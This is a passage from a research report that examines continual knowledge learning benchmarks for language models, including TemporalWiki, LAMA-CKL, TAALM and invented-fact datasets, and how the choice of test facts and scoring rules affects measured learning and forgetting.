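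Seo and colleagues give two reasons. First, the training text contains evidence for some Unchanged facts, so the model rehearses them. Second, one pass over a very large text at a low learning rate may teach few facts, while the many updates risk weakening the model's general ability to do the task.

### Can an 8% overlap move the score that far?

Seo and colleagues tested three months and found evidence in the same month's training text for 7.8%, 7.4% and 8.7% of Unchanged facts. These rates are plausible, since about 5% of all articles contribute to the differences, and the test facts may well come from articles that people edit more than average. The search probably misses some evidence. It found support for only 82% to 84% of the Changed facts, although TemporalWiki's matching step should guarantee it for all of them. The extra filtering may have removed some of that evidence. If the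 search missed evidence for Unchanged facts at the same rate, the true overlap would be nearer 10%.

The overlap can also build up over time. Each of the three months' texts had evidence for about 8% of the Unchanged facts used in the last test. By December, the model would have rehearsed 24% of those facts if each month covered different ones, but less than 9% if the same ones recurred.

Such overlap probably doesn't explain the whole drop in average perplexity. Suppose the first month's text also covered 8% of the Unchanged facts, and GPT-2's perplexity on the other 92% stayed the same. To account for the 46-point drop in the mean with K-Adapter, perplexity on the covered facts would have to fall by an average of 46 / 0.08, or about 570 points. But the average for all Unchanged facts started at 386, and perplexity can't fall below 1. The covered facts would therefore have to have started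 out much harder than the rest, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

Overlap with the training text could conceivably still explain K-Adapter's gain, because Jang and colleagues averaged the perplexities of individual facts, and a few very high values can dominate such an average. One fact with a perplexity of 100,000 adds 14 points to the mean of 6,935 facts. If three or four such facts were in the training text, they could account for the whole gain. A median would be far less sensitive to them.

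Comparing the two sets in the re-test gives a better argument against overlap. The training text had evidence for more than 80% of the Changed facts but only about 8% of the Unchanged ones. If this evidence explained why some methods do better than others, the difference between methods should be far bigger on the Changed set. The table shows how much lower (better) TAALM scored than standard fine-tuning, both with QLoRA.

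| Month | Unchanged facts with evidence | TAALM's advantage on Unchanged | Changed facts with evidence | TAALM's advantage on Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep–Oct | 7.8% | 5.98 | 83.6% | 5.79 |
| Oct–Nov | 7.4% | 5.52 | 81.8% | 5.38 |
| Nov–Dec | 8.7% | 5.70 | 83.3% | 5.28 |

TAALM's advantage is about the same on both sets, and if anything slightly bigger on the set whose facts were mostly missing from the text. With K-Adapter in place of QLoRA, it was 0.79 on both sets for September to October. A given method's Changed and Unchanged scores never differed by more than about 0.3. Whatever made one method better than another helped almost equally on facts in the training text and facts outside it.

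### One pass at a low learning rate

Seo and colleagues' other explanation fits this pattern better, although the learning rate is probably not the reason. They used a rate of 0.0001 for LAMA-CKL, where learning and forgetting do diverge, and report that the TemporalWiki settings follow those for LAMA-CKL. The peak rate in the GPT-2 experiment was also 0.0001.

The amount of repetition differs far more. LAMA-CKL trains on 500 documents thirty times, while TemporalWiki trains on 707,000 documents once. At 64 documents per step, the batch size that Seo and colleagues give for LAMA-CKL, LAMA-CKL takes about 240 steps and TemporalWiki about 11,000. So a model trained on TemporalWiki gets little practice on each fact, but its weights are updated many more times. The general effect of those updates may easily outweigh anything the model learns about a single fact, and there is no reason why it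 should differ between the two sets.

But a single pass can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 was also trained on the text once, and its scores mostly moved in opposite directions, especially after training on the format.

### What could move both scores at once

One possible explanation is how well a model fits the question format, as with GPT-2. The new template reads more naturally than the joined triples, but it is still a fixed form that a model can be better or worse at completing. TAALM has an advantage here because Seo and colleagues trained its weighting model to improve answers to TemporalWiki's first month of questions. But format can't explain everything, because RHO-1, which trains only on selected tokens and had no such preparation, scored between 4.4 and 4.7 on both sets, while standard fine-tuning scored around 10.

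General damage to the model is another possible explanation, but an ambiguity in the paper makes its severity hard to judge. Seo and colleagues label their scores as perplexity, but their formula omits the exponential, which would make the scores average log losses. If 10 is a true perplexity, TinyLlama gave each token of the right answer a probability of about one in ten after standard fine-tuning. If it is a log loss, the model was barely better than chance, because picking at random from TinyLlama's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4. In that case, fine-tuning with QLoRA had more or less broken the model, which would explain both bad scores.

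TinyLlama's training text probably also included most of the "Changed" facts, which Seo and colleagues don't discuss. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *TinyLlama* that they trained the model for about three passes, mostly on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the open dataset RedPajama. According to Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *RedPajama*, that dataset's Wikipedia text dates from 20 March 2023, well after the autumn 2021 changes that the re-test covers. A model this small won't retain most of its training text, but the Changed facts were no newer to it than the Unchanged ones, so they amount to a second retention set.

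The distinction was real for GPT-2, at least for newly true facts, because Jang and colleagues had updated the model only as far as August 2021. This may be the simplest reason the two experiments disagree.

A later use of TemporalWiki supports the idea that the two sets become one for newer models. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, whose knowledge runs to December 2023, on sentences that Wikipedia editors added or changed between November 2023 and January 2024, then tested it on TemporalWiki's questions from 2021.

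| Llama-3.2-3B | Unchanged (perplexity) | Changed (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2,263 | 1,961 |
| Plain training | 6,706 | 5,713 |
| Training with scheduled review of old text | 3,052 | 2,519 |

Plain training multiplied both perplexities by almost the same factor, 3.0 for Unchanged facts and 2.9 for Changed ones. With scheduled review, the factors were 1.35 and 1.28. Nobody had chosen this training text to teach either set, yet the two perplexities rose and fell together. Atreya and colleagues warn that both sets predate the model's cutoff and that the result tests only retention.

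The paper calls the tripling of perplexity a clear sign of catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting may explain part of it, but the same plain training lowered accuracy only from 50.2% to 43.0% on the paper's multiple-choice questions about older Wikipedia articles. Some of the rise in perplexity could come from the model getting worse at reading bare triples, or from a few facts with extremely high perplexities.

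### Separating rehearsal from the rest

Researchers could check the effect of overlap without any new training. They could split the Unchanged set into facts with and without evidence in the training text, then compare how the two groups' scores changed. If overlap were hiding forgetting, scores should fall clearly on the facts without evidence and hold steady on the others. Seo and colleagues could have made this comparison but report only the size of the overlap, and nobody else seems to have published one.

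Li and colleagues come closest. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on more than a hundred successive crawls of the web, from 2013 to 2024, and tested them on pages kept out of training. They then removed text from each month's test pages if it also occurred in that month's training set. This hardly changed how the methods compared with each other, which suggests that copied text had little effect on the comparison. However, the filter would miss a fact reworded on another page.

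Li and colleagues' Wikipedia results suggest that such restatement is common. The team dropped the Wikidata triples and measured how well the models predicted proper nouns in changed and unchanged passages. Even without replay, a model often did best on a given month's passages years after it had trained on that month's web text. The team suggests that the model can pick up the same knowledge from later crawls.

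Forgetting was correspondingly mild. On older web pages in general, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without replay was 0.058 worse in log perplexity than one trained from scratch on all the months at once, and with replay it was about level. On unchanged Wikipedia passages, the gap was 0.010 without replay and 0.007 with it. So for widely repeated facts, overlap is also part of real updates, because the new text keeps training the model on them. A benchmark without overlap measures retention of facts that the new text never repeats, and these may be a minority of the facts people ask about.

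Removing the overlap also changes which facts remain. Experiments described earlier suggest that answers that never occur in the new text are especially easy to lose. A set with no overlap will contain a larger share of those answers, so its retention score could fall because of a lack of rehearsal, a lack of the answer words, or both. To separate these effects, the facts without evidence need to be split further by whether the answer occurs anywhere in the training text. For instance, almost any month of Wikipedia will contain "Rome", even if nothing in it mentions where a particular actor died.

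Some newer designs avoid the problem by narrowing the training material. LAMA-CKL trains models only on documents about its learning set. *TempWiki*, a set of monthly Wikipedia changes in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), excludes its stable facts from training.

None of this removes the shared cause, but placebo training would control for it. Researchers would train a second copy of the model for just as long on Wikipedia differences, with every passage about the test facts removed. If both scores moved as far as they did in the real update, the cause would be format or general damage. Any difference between the real update and the placebo would be the effect of the facts themselves. The model's training cutoff also has to come before the changes. Jang and colleagues released the code that builds TemporalWiki, so researchers can make a dataset for the months after a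 newer model's cutoff instead of reusing the one from 2021.

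## Choosing facts the model does and does not already know

During an update, a model can only learn facts it doesn't already know and forget facts it does. TemporalWiki no longer separates these two kinds of fact for newer models, which were probably trained on its "changed" facts already. In LAMA-CKL, Seo and colleagues separated them by testing the models beforehand, choosing facts the models got wrong as the ones to learn and facts they got right as the ones to retain. As training goes on, the learning score clearly rises and the retention score falls. However, the selection guarantees part of that contrast, and nobody has measured how much.

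### The protocol and the 2024 results

Seo and colleagues took facts from LAMA's T-REx set, such as (Lochinvar, instance of, castle), along with their template sentences and Wikipedia passages. Before any update, they tested the facts on four model variants, TinyLlama and Llama 2 7B, each with QLoRA and with K-Adapter. A fact was eligible for the learning set, which they call To-Learn, if all four variants got it wrong and its relation is not on CKL's list of fixed relations. It was eligible for the retention set, Not-To-Forget, if all four got it right and its relation is on that list. They drew 500 facts for each set.

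For each fact to learn, Seo and colleagues picked one passage of more than 70 tokens that mentions both the subject and the object. The passages average 113 tokens. The model trains on all 500 passages for 30 epochs, and after each epoch it completes the template sentences for both the facts to learn and the facts to retain. Its learning score starts at 0% and its retention score at 100%. Seo and colleagues report the highest learning score, the epoch in which it occurred, and the retention score at that epoch. They also report the sum of the two scores, which they call Total Knowledge. A run takes 25 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards.

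The table gives their main results for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. All the methods use QLoRA except the two with K-Adapter.

| Method | Learned (%) | Kept (%) | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.5 | 81.7 | 16 |
| Mix-review | 8.0 | 79.9 | 25 |
| RecAdam | 10.0 | 79.3 | 24 |
| RHO-1 | 14.1 | 82.2 | 18 |
| K-Adapter | 12.6 | 99.8 | 30 |
| TAALM | 42.9 | 89.8 | 4 |
| TAALM with K-Adapter | 33.2 | 97.5 | 21 |
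| Oracle | 54.7 | 90.0 | 17 |

TAALM is Seo and colleagues' own method, in which a smaller model gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 for its likely usefulness. The training loss becomes −Σ wᵢ log pᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of token i and pᵢ is the probability that the model being trained gives it. In "The president of the US is Biden", most of the weight should go to "Biden". Oracle gives a weight of 1 to the answer and 0 to everything else. This requires having the answers in advance, so Oracle serves only as a point of comparison.

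With 500 facts, many of the differences in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. If a method's true score is p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/500). For plain fine-tuning's learning score, this is √(0.115 × 0.885/500), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±2.8 points. The margin is ±3.4 points for its retention score and ±4.3 for TAALM's learning score. RHO-1's lead of 2.6 points over plain fine-tuning in learning is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, 2.1 points. TAALM's lead of 8 points in retention is nearly four standard errors, and its lead in learning is far larger. Because all the methods were tested on the same questions, comparing them fact by fact would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals.

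K-Adapter's result fits the idea of a trade-off least well. Seo and colleagues say that its low learning score shows that its parameters hardly changed, and they don't compare it with the QLoRA methods because the architecture differs. But plain fine-tuning learned no more than K-Adapter, and it lost 18% of the old facts while K-Adapter lost almost none. So that loss wasn't necessary for learning that many facts.

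### What the screening improves

LAMA-CKL fixes several problems with earlier benchmarks. Its two scores are easier to compare than CKL's, because one is the share of known facts that the model still gets right and the other is the share of missed facts that it now gets right. Its answers are also similar in length, averaging 1.0 token in the learning set and 1.5 in the retention set.

The training text also contains far less of the old knowledge, so LAMA-CKL nearly meets a condition that *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) sets for any fair test of forgetting. A passage that states a footballer's position may also give his birthplace, and Seo and colleagues do not report checking for such overlap. But there are probably few such cases, because the 500 facts were drawn from many thousands.

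Finally, the repeated passes give the model a better chance to learn each fact than TemporalWiki's single pass does.

### Scores that can move in only one direction

Seo and colleagues argue that LAMA-CKL is the better benchmark for studying the trade-off because its learning score rises while its retention score falls. But the learning score starts at 0% and the retention score at 100%, so an update can only raise the first, lower the second, or do both, if it changes them at all. Comparing the updated model with the frozen one therefore can't produce the "both up" and "both down" patterns found with TemporalWiki.

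This hides both gains and losses. The early rise in recall that Palit and colleagues saw in OLMo came entirely from facts the model had initially missed. A retention set chosen by LAMA-CKL's rule would leave out those facts, so its score could only stay level or fall.

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so it can hide harm to the facts that the model is supposed to learn. If an answer already ranks too low to count as correct, training can push it lower while accuracy stays at zero. This happened with some models in an experiment described below.

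Better evidence of a trade-off would be a method forgetting more as it trains for longer and learns more. Seo and colleagues report that the two scores do diverge in this way during training, but TAALM's do so only briefly. Its learning score peaks around the fourth epoch and then declines, so the later epochs add no learning. Seo and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on tokens that the weighting model had wrongly favoured, and note that Oracle's score does not decline in this way.

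### Facts that were only just right

Selecting only facts the model scored perfectly on also makes regression to the mean likely. If researchers pick the cases that did best on one test, some will have done well partly by luck, so the group tends to do worse on the next. The frozen Llama 2 would score 100% again on the same sentences, but for some facts the right answer will have only narrowly beaten the next candidate. Almost any change to the weights can reverse that order, and the resulting errors look just like forgetting.

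Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model reliably recalls 1,000 facts and has a weak hold on another 1,000, each of which it has a 50% chance of getting right after any slight change to its weights. A single test would select 1,500 facts, 500 of them weak. After a slight, harmless change to the weights, the model would get 250 of those weak facts wrong, and its score would fall from 100% to 83% although it had forgotten nothing. If each fact had to pass two independent tests to be selected, the score would fall only to 90%, and with four tests it would fall only to 97%.

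Agreement among the four model variants therefore helps, but the four tests aren't independent, and together they are closer to two tests of each fact than to four. A newly added LoRA adapter doesn't change a model's output, because one of its two matrices starts at zero, so two of the variants are just TinyLlama and Llama 2 with their weights stored at low precision. The other two are the same models with untrained layers added.

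K-Adapter's retention of 99.8% is good evidence that luck was not the main cause of the losses. K-Adapter learned about as much as plain fine-tuning over 30 epochs, so it must have changed the model's answers, but it disturbed almost none of the facts tested for retention. If a large share of those facts had been borderline, more would probably have flipped. However, K-Adapter's changes may have been too gentle to upset even weak facts, while QLoRA's were not.

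Requiring this agreement also affects which facts the benchmark includes. If a model with 1.1 billion weights gets a fact right, the fact is probably well known and often repeated, so Llama 2 may be less likely to forget it than most other facts it has learned. The benchmark would then understate forgetting for typical facts.

A simple remedy is to select facts with one wording and test them with another. LAMA-CKL already has two wordings: template sentences and a "schematic" form that lays out the triple more systematically. Seo and colleagues drew a separate retention set for each because the models' accuracy differed between them, so a fact can count as known in one wording and unknown in the other. If they had selected with one wording and tested with the other, the frozen model would have started somewhat below 100%, and the drop from that starting point would be a fairer measure of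 forgetting.

### A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact was missing

The learning set has the opposite weakness, since a model can fail a question about a fact it knows. Because Llama 2 reads from left to right, it sees only the part of the sentence before the blank. The template for a person's occupation is "[X] is a [Y] by profession", and the template for the kind of thing something is is "[X] is a [Y]". In both cases, the model sees only "[X] is a" and has to guess which relation is being tested. Musical genre and instrument share the opening "[X] plays", so a model that answers "guitar" is marked wrong if the expected answer is "jazz". Seo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore used the schematic form to train their weighting model, but they tested with the template sentences.

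One relation in the learning set is "[X] maintains diplomatic relations with [Y]". A country has such relations with most of the world, but the test accepts only one answer, so a model with perfect knowledge would usually score zero. "Learning" the fact means learning which partner the test lists as correct. When Seo and colleagues collected low-scoring facts to train their weighting model, this relation was so over-represented that they reduced its share. They describe this correction only for that training data, not for the learning set.

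As in CKL, some facts in the retention set have several correct answers. Four of the set's relations (continent, country, administrative area and location) share the template "[X] is located in [Y]".

Training on any text of this kind might therefore raise the learning score without teaching the individual facts, because the model could learn what sort of answer usually follows "[X] plays". A baseline that always gives each relation's most common answer scored 22% on the full T-REx set. It would score lower here, because the screening removed facts the models already answered correctly, but even a lower score could account for much of the 11.5% that plain fine-tuning learned. Placebo training on passages about other musicians, companies and countries would show how much of the 11.5% depends on the facts themselves.

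The facts aren't new, either. T-REx dates from 2018, and both models had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. The models had therefore read about most facts in the learning set, but either hadn't retained them or couldn't produce them in this wording. The facts also don't tend to change. For example, one of the relations to learn is "instance of", as in Lochinvar being a castle. O'Neill and colleagues note from earlier research that models take longer to learn unfamiliar facts than facts they already contain, so a learning set that mixes half-remembered facts with unknown ones will not predict well how fast a model learns the news.

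As in CKL, the two sets also cover different relations, with employers, instruments and record labels among those to learn and birthplaces, languages and borders among those to retain. CKL needed this split to guess which facts would stay true. There is less reason for it in LAMA-CKL, which tests directly which facts the models know. Seo and colleagues could have drawn both sets from all 41 relations and compared birthplaces that the model knows with birthplaces that it doesn't.

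### TAALM's head start

TAALM's lead is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is tilted in its favour. Seo and colleagues trained its weighting model on 4,166 other LAMA facts that the models had mostly missed. For each fact, the weighting model assigns weights to the passage, and Llama 2 takes one training step with them. The procedure then measures Llama 2's error on the question about that fact, adjusts the weighting model to reduce the error, and resets Llama 2. In symbols, θ′ = θ − α∇L(passage; weights from φ), and then φ ← φ − β∇L(question; θ′), where θ and φ are the parameters of Llama 2 and the weighting model, and α and β are their learning rates.

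None of the 4,166 facts is in the test, but they are the same kind of fact, from the same source. The weighting model can therefore learn which words in a LAMA passage are likely to be the answer to a LAMA question. Seo and colleagues observe that it rarely misses place names, probably because so many of the questions concern places. The other methods were not given the 4,166 facts, and a fairer test would give them to each method.

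Seo and colleagues applied the weighting model trained on LAMA to TemporalWiki, where it improved on standard fine-tuning by about half as much as a weighting model trained on TemporalWiki's own questions (0.40 against 0.79 on unchanged facts in the first month tested, with K-Adapter). So some of what TAALM learns transfers to another benchmark, but about half of its advantage on TemporalWiki depended on training with that benchmark's questions.

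Oracle provides clearer evidence for training on selected tokens than TAALM does. It reached its best score after 17 epochs and plain fine-tuning after 16, so their training times were similar. By then Oracle had learned nearly five times as many facts and lost 10% of the old ones instead of 18%. Training on every word of a passage apparently causes a good deal of forgetting that has nothing to do with learning the fact. TAALM's retention score is harder to compare because Seo and colleagues measured it at the fourth epoch, after roughly 30 training steps, while plain fine-tuning had taken about 125.

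They chose those epochs using the test score itself, which inflates every method's score. If a method's true score were a steady 10% and each measurement varied randomly by about one point, the best of 30 independent measurements would be about 12%. Successive epochs are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller. This bias can't explain TAALM's lead, but it could change the ranking of the weaker methods. Choosing the epoch with a separate set of facts would remove it.

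Seo and colleagues also repeated the Llama 2 experiment five times, changing only the order of the training passages, and plotted the spread. These runs rule out a lucky order as the reason TAALM won, and the agreement of the four variants makes it less likely that the sets reflect one model's quirks. Neither check addresses the choice of relations, the ambiguous templates, the age of the facts, the selection of the best epoch or TAALM's practice on similar questions. Showing how much the result depends on the particular 500 facts would require drawing new sets and running the comparison again.

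### Little sign of use by others

Other groups don't seem to have published results on LAMA-CKL. Wizwand's page of benchmark scores, *Continual Knowledge Learning on LAMA CKL*, lists variants of TAALM dated July 2024, with figures that match the original paper. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) reviews benchmarks for continual learning and mentions CKL, TemporalWiki and TiC-LM but not LAMA-CKL. TAALM itself has had some attention, as the survey *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) lists it among new methods.

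The code and dataset are online, according to the NeurIPS 2024 abstract by Seo and colleagues, but the sets of facts fit only the models they screened. They recommend drawing new sets for any model outside the Llama family, and a current model will probably know many of the facts that Llama 2 missed. Each new model then gets its own test, so scores are hard to compare between models.

### Facts that the model cannot have seen

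If researchers invent the facts, they don't have to guess whether a model has already read them. *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Fictional Knowledge, a set of 130 Wikipedia-style passages about invented but realistic subjects. Each passage has 15 test sentences. Five repeat statements from the passage, five paraphrase them, and five require the model to combine several statements.

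They mixed the passages into about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts and trained OLMo on this text, starting from copies of the model saved at different stages of its original training. Of the 130 passages, 70 appeared ten times, each time in a new paraphrase, and 60 appeared only once. They measured learning as the percentage improvement in the average log probability of the right answers, and forgetting as the percentage drop in the average score on six general tests, mostly of school science and common sense. The table gives both for the 1-billion-weight model, with one pass over the text unless stated otherwise.

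| Setting | Early copy: learning | Early copy: forgetting | Final copy: learning | Final copy: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 22.6 | 7.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0004 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 23.5 |
| Learning rate 0.0004, three passes | 28.8 | 14.8 | 24.5 | 23.1 |

For the early copy, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 increased both learning and forgetting, as a trade-off would predict. Raising it further reduced learning and increased forgetting. For the final copy, every increase in the learning rate reduced learning and increased forgetting, while more passes over the text again increased both. So the same researchers, using the same facts, found a trade-off in some settings but not in others. They could see this because their measure of learning can fall as well as rise. For passages that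 the final copy saw only once, the right answers became less probable after the update. LAMA-CKL's scale would show this as zero, which would hide the decline.

Kim and colleagues explain the decline over training with "knowledge entropy", a measure of how evenly a model draws on the many stored vectors in its feed-forward layers (the parts of the network thought to hold much of its factual knowledge). Knowledge entropy falls during training, which suggests that new facts increasingly overwrite the same few vectors. For this report, the experiment's main weakness is its retention score, because the six tests don't measure whether the model still knows particular facts. A model could forget many people's birthplaces without getting worse at common sense.

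In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared invented facts with real ones. They call a fact familiar if the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, and they trained only on unfamiliar facts. The invented facts were 2,000 random pairs of eight-character strings. The real ones were 2,000 questions each from PopQA, which covers obscure subjects, and TriviaQA. They trained a model on one set until it got everything right, trained it on a different set, and then tested it on the first. The table gives the percentage it still got right, averaged over three choices of the second set.

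| First set | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, general text added in second stage | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 17.8 | 36.8 | 15.0 |
| PopQA | 46.0 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | 37.8 | 90.5 | 83.2 |

Both models forgot the random strings far more readily than the real facts. Testing Mistral only on random strings would show near-total forgetting, while testing it only on trivia would show a modest loss. The choice of facts also affects how effective a remedy appears. Mixing general text into the second stage helped Llama 3 retain most of the real facts but only doubled its low score on random strings. Chen and colleagues checked that this text didn't overlap with the facts.

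Their design also makes regression to the mean much less of a worry than it is with screening, because the model starts at 100% on the first set after being taught those facts, and the researchers didn't have to select ones it happened to get right. The design's drawback is that the model has only just memorised these facts. Knowledge it gathered from many documents during its original training may be more durable, or may at least fail in a different way.

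### The cost in realism

Real news is connected to things the model already knows. When a company gets a new chief executive, articles explain why the old one left and what the new one plans to do, and many outlets report the same event in different words. A random string has no such connections. The Fictional Knowledge passages are more natural, but the model knows nothing about their subjects beforehand, so they test whether it can add a fact but not whether it can replace one. Invented facts about real subjects would test replacement, but they can conflict with the rest of the model's training data. Most of the twenty facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught their model had this problem because they contradict what is true.

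Researchers can make invented updates more lifelike. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* includes a dataset of 1,000 simulated updates with 3.3 million tokens of supporting text. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the text described the event that caused the change in 40% of cases and its consequences in 42%. The paper contrasts this with earlier datasets in which every update only swaps one name for another, and notes that many benchmarks provide no evidence for a new fact beyond a statement of the fact itself. Once a dataset of invented facts is public, later models may train on it, so researchers would need to generate new facts for each new model.

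Researchers can also use real facts if they know exactly what text the model was trained on. *LMEnt* (2025) provides 12 language models together with their full training text, in which every mention of a person, place or other entity is marked and searchable. With such models, a tester could pick real facts that never appeared in the training text, and could sort the known ones by how often they appeared. The tester would then have a record of what the model was exposed to, instead of having to infer it from right or wrong answers. However, these models were trained on far less text than current ones, so their forgetting may not be typical.

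## Deciding what counts as knowing or forgetting a fact

After choosing test facts, researchers must decide what counts as a right answer. The choice matters because a model can seem to keep a fact by one measure and lose it by another. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty invented facts, it ended up failing every question about some of them, even though the statements of those facts kept most of the likelihood they had gained in training. A low retention score may therefore mean that a fact is gone, or only that the model no longer produces it.

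### One fact under several scoring rules

Take the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, and the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in". Suppose an update changes a model's probabilities for the next word like this (the numbers are made up):

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Rome | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Before the update the model answers "Florence", and afterwards it answers "the city of Florence". Under exact match, this counts as forgetting. Perplexity rises from 3.3 to 4, a slight loss. On a multiple-choice test between Florence and Rome, the model gets full marks both times, and its preference for Florence grows from 1.2:1 to 2.5:1. Someone grading the full answers would accept both. None of these scores shows whether the model could answer the question if it were reworded.

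Perplexity detects small changes, but it compares the right answer with everything else that could come next, including other ways of giving the same answer. This partly explains why TemporalWiki's unnatural joined triples have such high perplexities. Perplexities also aren't comparable between models that split text differently. If one model treats an answer as a single token with probability 1/16, its perplexity is 16. If another splits the answer into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the answer is just as likely, but the perplexity is 4.

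Still, answer perplexity is related to recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared it with graded answers in four models and found that it tended to be lowest for questions the models answered completely and higher for those they answered partly or wrongly. But this compares different questions within a fixed model. An update can raise or lower the perplexity of all answers at once, which is harder to interpret.

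Perplexity can also overstate what a model knows when the answer is several tokens long, because researchers give the model the correct earlier tokens before scoring each later one. A model that would never start its answer with "Andrew" can still get credit for "Cuomo" once it has been given "Andrew". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such help can matter by editing individual facts in models and then testing them on the same questions in two ways. The models scored 95.6% on average when the test supplied the correct earlier tokens and cut the output off at the length of the right answer, but 38.9% when they answered freely and another model graded them.

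The score of one editing method, GRACE, dropped from 98.3% to 1.2% on Llama 2. Yang and colleagues found that this was mainly because the model added false information after giving the right answer. That makes the answer bad for a user, but it doesn't show that the edit failed to store the fact.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood avoid some of these problems because they compare the right answer only with selected wrong ones. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) use a teacher model to write a true and a false continuation of the same context, similar in length and style. The tested model passes if it gives the true continuation a higher probability, counting only as many tokens of each as the shorter one contains. They designed the test because perplexity over a whole text depends heavily on common words and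 style, so it can improve without the model learning the facts. They acknowledge that a model that prefers a true statement to a false one wouldn't necessarily produce it, because a third answer could be more likely than either.

The way answers are scored can change which editing method looks best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) applied four editing methods to GPT-J and scored the results in three ways. On the CounterFact dataset, the MEMIT method came first by multiple choice (86.6%), third when they searched the model's free text for the answer (46.2%), and last when they counted how many answer tokens were the model's top choice (31.2%). The unedited model already scored 61.4% by multiple choice, so that measure also leaves less room for improvement.

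A multiple-choice score can be too high if the options give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. The score can also be too low if the model loses the ability to use the format. In experiments by Atreya and colleagues, TinyLlama's accuracy on questions about older articles fell from 54.3% to 11.7% after plain training on new Wikipedia text. The questions follow the style of MMLU, a four-option test on which random guessing gives 25%. A model that had only lost the facts should still score near 25%, so much of the drop probably has another cause.

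Free answers are closer to what users see, but grading them by searching for the right string is risky because a long answer may contain it by accident. In one of Pohl and colleagues' examples, the model had to say where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It described his career in parliament and then said he was born in Rome, and the search counted "Rome" as a correct answer. A grading model that has the reference answer can catch this error, and it can also accept different wording, such as "the city of Florence". *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends such grading and finds that it changes the ranking of several models.

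Even a perfect grader can assess only what the model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, every sample was wrong. They then added the right answer to the samples and scored all the candidates with a classifier trained on the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although it appeared in none of the model's samples. The classifier also ranked answers better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, so likelihood-based measures can miss stored knowledge too.

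Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the Wikipedia text that precedes it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions, two in each direction. For example, one question is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 25% to 33% of them. Most models did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse on them in multiple choice.

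Calderon and colleagues also compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. But those facts came from the models' original training, where they had probably appeared in many forms. Recall of facts taught in an update depends more on how the question is worded. For example, *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) found lower scores on unseen paraphrases than on the training template in a 24-month stream of Wikidata changes. *ForgetBench* (2026) reports this difference as a separate score. Reusing the training sentence as the test question could therefore inflate the learning score but have little effect on the retention score for older facts.

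### Answers guessed from the template or the name

A model can also often guess the answer to a LAMA-style probe without knowing anything about the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin et al., 2021) tested BERT-large on LAMA's T-REx relations and on a new dataset, WIKI-UNI. WIKI-UNI has the same 41 relations and is similar in size, but every possible answer to a relation occurs equally often. The share of correct answers fell from 30.4% on T-REx to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

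BERT's answers hardly adapted to the new questions. On average, the five most common correct answers for each relation made up less than 8% of WIKI-UNI, but BERT's five most common predictions made up 52% of its predictions. Cao and colleagues also removed the subject, leaving only "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions with the subject. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly guessed from the template, with some guidance from the subject.

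They found that a template may score higher only because it leads to better guesses. For work location, LAMA's template "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%. Another group's automatic search had replaced it with "[X] was born in [Y]", which scored 40.3% even though it is about birthplace. For citizenship, "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored 0%, while "[X] returned to [Y]" scored 43.6%. CKL uses the original template for both relations. Its scores come from other models, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the wording could still have a large effect.

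A model can also guess the answer from the subject's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French-speaking actor, whose surname sounds Italian. Its correct answer about Marais is therefore weak evidence that it knew anything about him.

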